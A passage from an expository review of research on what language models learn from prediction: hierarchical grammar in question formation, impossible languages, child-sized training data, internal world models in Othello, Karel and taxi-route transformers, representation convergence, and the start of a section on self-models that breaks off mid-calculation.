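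Training on the statement isn't strictly necessary, though. A single transformer that read the whole example from left to right, but was trained to predict only the question, averaged 60% on English questions in its best setting, with perfect scores on three of five seeds. It did as well as language modelling on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones.

### A grammar as a short description

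Ahuja and colleagues' explanation for the advantage of language modelling is that a hierarchical grammar describes whole sentences more simply than a linear one, even if "move the first auxiliary" is the simpler instruction for forming a question. They compared grammars using Bayes' rule:

log posterior = log prior + log likelihood + a constant

The likelihood measures how well a grammar predicts the sentences, and the prior favours grammars with fewer symbols and rules. In the team's prior, for instance, each additional grammatical symbol halves the probability assigned to the number of symbols. The team applied this to subject-verb agreement, first with 120 sentence types and then with 12. A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The table leaves out a constant that is the same for every grammar.

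| Grammar | Log prior, 120 types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Log posterior, 120 types | Log posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any category can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar scores best by 229 units, because it can use the same rules for a phrase wherever the phrase occurs. It needs 25 grammatical symbols and 38 rules, compared with 41 symbols and 63 rules for the linear grammar. The list fits the data best, but its length outweighs the better fit. With only 12 types, reusing rules helps less, and the grammar that allows any order scores best.

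Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from each set behaved accordingly. Those trained on 120 types almost always chose the verb that agrees with the subject. Those trained on 12 types predicted sentences that follow the hierarchical rule about as well as sentences that follow the linear rule.

This is suggestive, but a match on two datasets is limited evidence, and the larger dataset also has more varied sentences. The result held over a wide range of strengths for the preference for small grammars. But the calculation ranks written grammars, while a transformer stores weights, and it is unclear whether a short grammar always corresponds to a solution that gradient descent can reach easily.

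### Two rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also looked inside a language model partway through training, when it gave the hierarchical answer for 30% of the test questions. They searched for sets of attention heads to remove. Removing one set left a network that scored 100%, and removing another left one that scored 0% but still handled all the familiar sentences correctly. The model therefore contained subnetworks for both rules, and its behaviour was a mixture of the two.

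The search for the hierarchical network used 100 of the separating sentences, so the search itself could have supplied the rule. But the same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so training must have supplied much of what the search found. The linear network became detectable at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both remained detectable until the end of training.

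When the team added 10,000 questions that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 training examples, they could no longer find a linear network, even after trying 128 search settings. Ambiguous data therefore seem to keep both rules in the model. But competition between separate sets of heads isn't the whole explanation, because models with a single head per layer averaged about 70% on the test questions, yet the search reliably found neither rule in them.

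*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) similarly found that, on question formation, removing attention heads had little effect on familiar sentences but tended to lower accuracy on sentences where the grammatical rule and the shortcut give different answers. Tests on familiar sentences can therefore miss the parts of a network that matter most for new ones.

### Sentences inside sentences

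The training questions in these experiments are ambiguous, but the rest of the training data is less so. In half of the examples, the network only has to repeat a statement. Some of these statements have a clause inside the subject, which linguists call centre embedding, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the questions the same and changed only the statements, training transformers with 50 random seeds for each version.

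All 50 models failed to learn the hierarchical rule when they had no statements to repeat. All 50 also failed when the only statements were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. Most models learned the rule when every statement they repeated had centre embedding, although they had never seen a question formed from such a statement.

Qin and colleagues explain this by how each type of sentence links nouns to their auxiliaries. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", each auxiliary closely follows the noun it agrees with, so nearby words are enough to predict "does" and "do". In "My unicorn that the dogs do like does move", the model has to connect "does" with "unicorn" across another noun and another verb. A model can track such links more efficiently by using sentence structure than by using a list of word sequences.

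This may also help explain why the training objective matters. A network with a loss only on its output can repeat a statement word by word without working out which noun goes with which verb. A language model also has to predict the statement when it first appears, with nothing to copy.

Mixing the two types of statement made training unreliable. The team measured how much a model's accuracy on the test questions jumped around:

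total variation = average of |accuracy now − accuracy 2,000 steps earlier|

If accuracy goes from 20% to 80%, then to 30% and 90%, it changes by 60, 50 and 60 points, so the total variation, which is the average change, is about 57 points. A model that stays at 100% has a total variation of zero. More runs swung back and forth like this with mixed data. The stable runs all ended near 0% or near 100%, and with some mixtures the random seed determined which. Loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were steady and nearly identical in every run, so they could not be used to predict these differences.

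The variety of the statements had a separate effect. When the centre-embedded statements used fewer than five different syntax trees, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 trees, accuracy swung back and forth. With 50 or more, the models reliably applied the hierarchical rule to new structures too. But when 99% of the statements were right-branching, adding variety to the remaining 1% made models commit to the linear rule. Variety pushed models towards some general rule, and the share of centre-embedded sentences influenced which one.

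Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to this competition in the data. When the statements all favored the same rule, models learned it directly. When the statements conflicted, training became unstable, which allowed a late change from the linear rule to the hierarchical one.

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained the same transformer on two kinds of artificial text. One came from a grammar with nested phrases, and in the other each token depended only on the few tokens before it. On the nested text, the model learned which tokens could come next by about step 4,000. A structural probe recovered the syntax trees well only later, with about 90% of the links correct in the middle layers. At around step 6,000 the model also developed induction heads, which are attention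 heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current context and copy what followed it. Models trained on the other text did not develop them. This shows that the training data had a strong effect, but not that nesting alone caused it, because the second text also lacked other long-range patterns.

### How much is built in?

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that language models do not start as blank slates. Attention favours certain relations between words, layers limit which representations can form, and the division into tokens sets the smallest units. They call these design choices, along with the choice to train on next-token prediction, a "digital genome" and a form of "implicit nativism".

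The experiments on questions support part of this argument, because depth, the training objective and even a limit on hidden values changed how networks generalised. But these choices create a much weaker bias than an innate grammar that excludes rules based on word position. All 50 of Qin and colleagues' transformers missed the hierarchical rule when the statements were right-branching, but the same design usually learned it when the statements were centre-embedded.

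A learner with human-like biases should also have trouble with languages that people could not learn. Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn such "impossible" languages just as easily as real ones. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by altering English text in various ways and training GPT-2 small on each altered language with five random seeds. Some languages had their words shuffled at random. Others had the same shuffle for all sentences of the same length, or had the word order reversed. The subtlest had rules based on counting words. In one of these, the marker P for a plural verb comes four words after the verb, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P". In the comparison language, it comes straight after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf".

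GPT-2 learned the English-like languages more efficiently. Its losses clearly differed after about 500 steps, and were highest on random shuffles, then fixed shuffles. Models trained on languages with counting rules were also worse at telling correct marker positions from incorrect ones. They still developed organised internal mechanisms for the counting rules, so these languages were harder to learn but not impossible.

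### Objections to the impossible languages

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the hardest language was random, and that models learn several of the orderly impossible languages easily. The first point is correct. A sentence of ten different tokens has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If the words of an English sentence largely determine their order, shuffling them at random can add as much as log₂ 10! = 21.8 bits per sentence, or 2.2 bits per token. Even a perfect learner would have this extra loss, so it is not evidence about GPT-2's biases.

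The objection does not apply to the fixed shuffles, because they lose no information. Anyone who knows the shuffle can recover the original sentence, so a perfect learner would reach the same loss as on English. GPT-2's difficulty with these languages must come from how it learns. One likely reason is that shuffling moves related words apart. A bias toward text that keeps related words close together suits human languages, but it is not a bias toward hierarchical grammar.

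The counting languages have a different problem. In a reply cited by *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Hunter (2025) states in the title that Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". Constituents are phrases that act as units, such as "his very messy bookshelf". In the English-like comparison language, the marker comes directly after the verb, so a model can learn its position without recognising any phrase. The experiment therefore compares a short distance between verb and marker with a longer one, rather than a rule about structure with a rule about word order.

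The results also change with the language and the amount of data. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the method to other languages and found no stable boundary between real languages and their impossible versions. The impossible version was often easier for models to learn. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a negation rule based on whether a number is odd or even nearly doubled GPT-2's loss on a small dataset compared with natural English. On a larger dataset, the loss with this rule was 0.97 times that of natural English, while the loss on reversed English was still 1.26 times as high.

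Together, these studies contradict the claim that language models learn every impossible language as easily as English, but they do not show that transformers have a bias for the kind of grammar people use.

### Training on as much text as a child hears

The amount of data may matter as much as its form. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) notes that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If we treat tokens as words, that is about 150,000 times as much.

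Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train good models on far less text than usual. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its aims as cheaper training and a better understanding of what lets people learn language so efficiently. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two standard tracks and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. These limits apply to text, not computation, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the standard rules let models go through the text ten times.

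According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best entry for English had scored 80.75% on the BLiMP minimal pairs by May 2026, after training on about 100 million words. The best scores on similar tests were 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, both after training on 50 million words. These scores are well above chance, but they do not show whether the models follow hierarchical rules, because a shortcut is enough to get many of the pairs right.

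Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by training transformers on child-sized text and using questions that separate the two rules. The transformers scored close to chance on these questions, and restoring the direct examples that the team had removed made little difference. The score went from 55.7% to 55.0% at 10 million words, and from 53.8% to 54.1% at 50 million. With the artificial sentences, by contrast, 10,000 direct examples among 110,000 were enough to decide which rule the models learned. Such examples made up only about 0.2% of sentences in the child-sized text, which may be too few.

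The models stayed close to chance on questions about statements such as "The man who the boy did see will leave", where the inner clause has its own subject, even after training on 100 million words. Children also find such clauses harder than those in "The man who did read the book will leave", but they improve quickly. In one study they formed 38% of questions correctly between the ages of about three and four and a half, and 80% over the following year or so. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on Yang and colleagues' test. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, since the children had to produce questions and the models only had to give the correct one a higher probability.

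### Brackets before English

Researchers can also give a model a bias without changing its architecture, by training it on something else first. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on strings of brackets. In one language, bracket pairs are always nested, as in ([{}]). In another, pairs of different types can cross, as in ([{])}. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to track which brackets are still open, much as it has to track a subject until its verb appears.

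The team then trained models with 160 million weights on about 665 million tokens of web text. Training briefly on either bracket language first lowered the later loss on English more than the same amount of extra English did. Crossing brackets worked best. 500 steps of bracket training were enough, and longer training helped less. Starting with random strings raised the later loss, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. Unlike extra English, crossing brackets also improved the grammar scores.

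In a larger test, a model with a billion weights reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens, even counting the bracket tokens. Attention heads that formed during bracket training remained important for the model's grammar. Crossing brackets worked, which suggests that strict nesting is not essential and that practice with several open links at once may be enough.

This head start did not clearly help with the hardest constructions. Yang and colleagues tested three methods on 10 million words of text, a child-sized amount: a similar start on brackets, a bias towards recent words that faded during training, and a method that steers attention to follow syntax trees. Brackets combined with the recency bias helped with limits on where a question word can originate. Only the trees gave a clear gain on question formation, and it was small compared with the effect of trees in McCoy and colleagues'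 networks. The trees also gave the best results on broad grammar tests, but better average grammar did not guarantee a better choice between these two rules.

### Which factors change the outcome

Experiments on question formation have shown effects of all four factors.

| Factor | What the researchers changed | Hierarchical answers on the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Sequential GRU or tree-based network | 1% or 99% |
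| Objective | Loss on the question only, or on every token | At most 60%, or 76% |
| Data | Repeated statements without or with centre embedding | None of 50 models learned the rule, or most did |
| Training length | Stopping when familiar sentences reached their peak, or after 300,000 steps | A little under 40%, or a little under 90% |

The evidence is strongest for data, because Qin and colleagues changed only the data and the effect held across many seeds. Architecture has the largest effect, but the tree-based network also received correct syntax trees, which no child or language model gets. The effects of the objective and of long training depend on the other conditions. Most sequence-to-sequence models did not learn the grammatical rule even after long training, and language modelling did not produce it when the statements had no centre embedding.

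All four effects were found using artificial sentences with a vocabulary of about 75 words. Ordinary text mixes centre-embedded and right-branching sentences, and varies in many other ways. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of rule is least predictable with such mixtures, but they caution that their findings may not hold for larger models.

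## Does prediction produce representations of meaning?

The networks that learned to form questions had to learn which auxiliary belongs to "unicorn", but not what a unicorn is. Whether language models also learn meaning depends on which of at least three senses of the word is intended. The first is similarity between words, as when "cat" is closer in meaning to "dog" than to "Tuesday". The second is the situation a text describes. From "Ann put the key in the box and carried the box to the garage", a reader can infer that the key is now in the garage, although this is never stated. The third is reference, the link between a word and the things in the world it stands for, which allows someone who hears "key" to pick one up.

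### The argument that form is not enough

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding e means recovering i. Training text contains e but not i, because what speakers intend to communicate concerns things outside language.

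Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable, learns to predict the replies from statistical patterns, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", and when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, but their training usually includes people's ratings of their answers and often images as well, so their answers don't clearly show what a model can learn from form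 alone.

Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments is closer to what researchers can test. In it, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and someone then asks it to run a program. They argue that this is impossible because the form of the code contains no information about what the instructions do.

The usual reply is that the world shapes what people write, so a network predicts text better if it tracks the state of a situation wherever that state affects what comes next. Bender and Koller partly agree. They grant that whatever the octopus learns reflects the islanders' intentions, and they call similarity between words a "weak reflection" of meaning. Experiments can show how much of a situation a network recovers from text, but not whether a recovered structure with no link to the things the text describes counts as meaning.

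### What sentence structure contributes to word meaning

Verbs are hard to learn by watching. In an earlier study, adults saw muted videos of mothers playing with their children and guessed which word the mothers were using. They identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Given only the structure of the sentences, they identified 51.7% of the verbs. A verb like "think" doesn't refer to anything visible, but it takes a whole clause, as in "I think it's raining", which suggests that it describes a state of mind. Linguists call this use of sentence structure to infer meaning syntactic bootstrapping.

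In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025) tested whether language models depend on structure in the same way. They trained small versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, on about 10 million tokens of speech to children. Each model trained on one of three versions of the text, with five random seeds per version.

| Version | What changed | Example for the verb "eat" |
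|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | you can eat your supper when it's cooked |
| Words replaced | The other content words became random words of the same part of speech | you can eat your one when it's built |
| Order shuffled | The words stayed but their order was lost | can when cooked eat it's your you supper |

RoBERTa then had to fill in the missing verb in about 110,000 ordinary sentences. GPT-2 had to give a sentence a higher probability than copies of it with a different verb of similar frequency. Both models did worst after training on the shuffled text. Shuffling reduced accuracy more on verbs for mental states than on verbs for physical actions. GPT-2's accuracy fell by 9 points on mental verbs and 5 points on physical ones.

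For nouns, by contrast, replacing the surrounding words did more harm than shuffling. This is evidence that shuffling doesn't simply destroy more information or make ordinary test sentences look unfamiliar, since either problem should have affected nouns as well. The number of noun phrases around a verb is supposed to be an important clue to its meaning, so keeping noun phrases intact during shuffling should have helped the models learn verbs, but it did not.

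Both tests measure how well a model identifies which word fits a context, which is also what training rewards. Zhu and colleagues say they use distribution as a stand-in for meaning. Their results show where a model's information about verb similarity comes from, but a model could pass the tests without representing the act of eating.

### A board inferred from lists of moves

To test whether a network tracks the situation a text describes, researchers need to know the true state of that situation. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on all the earlier colour changes.

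The training text consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C5. The network, called Othello-GPT, was not given the rules or the board, and the names of neighbouring squares started out as unrelated tokens. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

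They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. A linear probe had an error rate of at least 20%.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probe had failed because it used the wrong categories. Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. These categories also let a single rule for legal moves cover both players, instead of one rule for each.

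To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, both teams edited that representation. Li and colleagues adjusted the activity until their probe gave a different colour for one disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity at each layer. These results answer the doubt Krakauer and colleagues raised about whether the board representation affects the predictions at all.

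The network's representation of the board may not be the only thing that drives its move predictions. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. Late in a game, most empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so the network could use a shortcut in place of much of the calculation. Editing the board representation in late positions still changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the network combines the board with simpler rules.

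Othello also gives a simple example of what text doesn't determine about reference. If we swap the letter and the number in every move of a legal game, so that C5 becomes E3, we get another legal game, because the starting position is symmetrical about its diagonal. The two are equally likely among random games, so no number of move lists would be enough to determine whether the letters stand for columns or rows on a real board. The network can learn how the squares relate to each other, but someone would have to show it which square on the board each label refers to.

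### Programs that steer a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023) tested a small real counterpart of the Java thought experiment in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Each program had 6 to 10 instructions, drawn from a set of five: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the training text included five starting grids and the five grids that the program turns them into. It never included the grids in between, after each single instruction.

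By the end of training, the transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. This figure stayed at about 10% for the first half of training. In the third quarter, the programs became more varied but were still mostly wrong, and accuracy rose steeply only in the last quarter.

Jin and Rinard recorded the transformer's activity while it wrote each program. They then trained probes to read where the robot was after each instruction, which way it faced and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Over the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose closely in step with the share of correct programs (R² between 0.82 and 0.90).

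But the transformer might store only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might learn to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the recorded activity and changed what the instructions mean. One version swapped left and right. The other gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "move", for example, turned the robot left. They then recalculated the robot's path and trained new probes to read it from the same activity. If the activity stored only a list, probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones.

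| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did better with the real meanings, so the activity contains more than a list, but it is hard to say how much more. Under the real meanings, the two marker instructions leave the robot's position and direction unchanged. In the last column, every instruction can change one of them, which makes the path harder to follow whatever the transformer encodes. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the best probe then lost only 1.7 points. A small loss is expected because the swapped path is roughly a mirror image of the real one, but it also means that the probes may be computing much of the robot's state themselves. The swap changes only what the probe has to learn,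 so unlike the edits to Othello-GPT, it cannot show that the transformer uses the robot's state to choose instructions.

The experiment counts against one of Bender and Koller's conditions. They granted that code with unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, could teach a model what programs mean, but only if the model's developers had equipped it to interpret such tests. Jin and Rinard's transformer had a standard design and was trained only to predict the next token. The experiment did not test the harder case, in which the text contains no inputs or outputs.

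### A street map with impossible streets

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a network has the right model of a situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

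They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links between them.

- The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Whatever can follow one of them can follow the other, so the test checks whether continuations the transformer accepts after one route are also acceptable to it after the other.
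- The distinction test takes two routes that end in different situations. It looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them, and checks whether the transformer separates the two routes at the same points.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) | Valid routes with random detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
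| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but failed after a few forced detours. Even the transformer trained on random walks did badly on compression. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, and it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

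Othello-GPT showed a similar contrast. The version trained on random games passed both tests, while the one trained on championship games failed them, even though it predicted mostly legal moves. The championship collection was also far smaller, so strategic play may not be the only cause of the failure.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, revisited the question by examining the random-walk transformer's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from this activity at least 90% of the time. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting from the activity the direction for its current intersection and adding the direction for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 sampled cases, the transformer then chose the turn that leads from the new location to the destination. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when they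 inserted a random intersection instead, and never when they made no edit.

To test for streets, they inserted an intersection, gave the transformer a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to crowding. The transformer represents more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap. On long routes far from the destination, which are rare in the training data, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become the strongest. The transformer then makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the current one. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, the transformer's activity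 represented the correct intersection for both routes, although 94 of the pairs failed the test.

The intervention results only partly support the explanation. When the team continually strengthened the signal for the true location, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1. The defence does not extend to the other two transformers, for which the original conclusion still holds. The team could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the one trained on shortest routes and only 17.1% in the one trained with varying traffic. A shortest route visits few of the possible paths through a city, so a network can predict it well without learning how most streets connect.

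### Orbits without a law of gravity

A map that is present and in use may still be too specialised for new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an inductive bias probe. Someone who understands a domain should generalise from a few examples in ways that fit its structure. The researchers therefore fine-tune a trained network (train it a little further) on a small set of new questions whose answers depend only on the true state. They repeat this with many sets of questions, then check whether the network gives matching answers for inputs in the same state and different answers for inputs in different states.

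They applied the method to a transformer with 109 million weights that had trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When the team fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force, it did poorly. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the transformer's predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

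The test is a little unfair because the training sequences contain almost no information about one quantity in the formula, the planet's own mass. Light and heavy bodies fall at the same rate, so a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. That could explain why mass is missing, but not why distance is missing too.

In Othello, the networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the full board, and some placed discs wrongly but still produced boards with the right legal moves. This is compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, because a network can use a board to choose moves and still, when trained further on a new task, build on a coarser grouping that was enough for the old one. The taxi transformer contained both a detailed representation and a coarser grouping. Beckmann and colleagues found that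 its codes for intersections with the same legal turns were similar but distinguishable. They also found that this similarity made it less harmful to confuse two intersections, since a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* why the orbit transformer had not learned about force. One cause was how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring intervals were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear map recovered positions from these vectors only roughly (R² = 0.86), and a network that cannot measure distance accurately has little chance of computing an inverse-square law.

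Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use.

| Positions visible | Shape of the ellipse (R² of probe) | Force (R² of probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

When the transformer was given a long history of the planet's positions, it represented the orbit as an ellipse to continue, as Johannes Kepler had. When it was given only two positions, it represented force, as Isaac Newton's account requires. Two positions are enough in principle because they give the planet's location and velocity. This evidence is weaker than an intervention would provide, because it comes from linear probes and because force in these simplified simulations depends only on the planet's position.

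The ellipse version also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. In both studies the planets did not pull on each other, so their orbits were almost exactly elliptical. A network that learned ellipses had found an abstraction that suited its task well. Representing force becomes useful when a model has to handle motion that ellipses do not describe, such as that of three bodies of similar mass, but the training data contained no such cases.

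### Do different models converge on one representation?

Each network in these experiments was trained on one kind of data from one small world. In 2024 Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between text models and image models, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

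The claim bears on reference. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model receives large collections of text and photographs with nothing connecting them, and it cannot match "cute" to the part of a picture the word describes. If text and images did lead to the same internal layout, one could in principle line up the two layouts and match "dog" to pictures of dogs without labels.

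To compare two models, researchers give both the same items, for example as photographs to one and as captions to the other. Global measures compare how the two models arrange the whole set of items. Local measures count how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size alone can raise these scores.

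The first is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. Many global measures start from the covariances between the dimensions of one model and those of the other. For two unrelated representations with standardised dimensions, the expected sum of the squared covariances is not zero but

d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions and n is the number of items. With 1,001 items and 100 dimensions each, this is 10, and with 1,000 dimensions each it is 1,000. After the usual scaling, chance similarity still grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. Local measures largely escape the problem. If a researcher compares the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 1,001 items, unrelated models share an average of 10/1,000, or 1%, however wide they are.

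Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the highest score tends to be higher for deeper models by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption goes with which photograph and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the trend towards global agreement in larger models largely disappeared. Text and image models still agreed significantly on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are near each other.

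*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) complicates this division between local and global. Under a loose criterion for agreement, both kinds of similarity remained after correction, and larger vision models generally showed more similarity. As the criterion became stricter, both kinds weakened and the advantage of larger models faded. So models seem to share a rough arrangement but differ in its finer details.

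Even if a text model and an image model arrange concepts in the same way, that arrangement need not come from the world. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they often choose the same things. Both models could place dogs near leashes because of those choices, without either representing reality more accurately.

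## Does training produce a model of the self?

A self-model is a representation of a system's own properties that affects the system's output. A network trained on taxi routes can benefit from representing the city, because the city affects which turns come next. It is less clear why training would lead a language model to represent its own properties, since they had no effect on text that people wrote before the model existed. Yet chatbots readily describe themselves, for example as unsure of an answer or unwilling to lie. These descriptions could come from a self-model, or simply from training text about how AI assistants behave.

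### Four meanings of "self-model"

Researchers have used the idea for at least four abilities, which need not occur together.

| What the model represents | A question that tests for it | What could reward it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is speaking in the text | Is the writer of this letter angry? | Predicting text by many different people |
| Its own reliability | Will you get this question right? | Penalties for its own wrong answers |
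| Its own trained dispositions | Do you tend to take risks? | Tasks in which success depends on its own later choices |
| Its own current internal states | Has something just altered your processing? | Checking whether its earlier words match what it was about to say |

Training on human text directly rewards a model only for representing the speaker, not itself. For example, a model predicts a letter better if it tracks the writer's mood and knowledge. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) explains that pretraining gives a network no reason to represent itself, because the text is fixed in advance and the network never encounters the consequences of its own output. The paper describes a common view of pretrained models as "simulators", which can continue a text in any character's voice but have no identity of their own.

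Post-training, the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant, typically trains the model only on the assistant's words. It can also select those words for qualities other than likelihood, such as success at a task. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so facts about the model start to affect its score.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Half the questions are about chemistry and half about football. Model A gets 90% of the chemistry questions right and 20% of the football questions, and model B does the reverse. Both therefore average 55%. If all a model has to go on is a description of AI systems in general, which puts their accuracy at 55%, its best policy is to answer everything:

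0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 points per question

If model A answers only the chemistry questions, it earns

½ × (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ × 0 = 0.40 points per question

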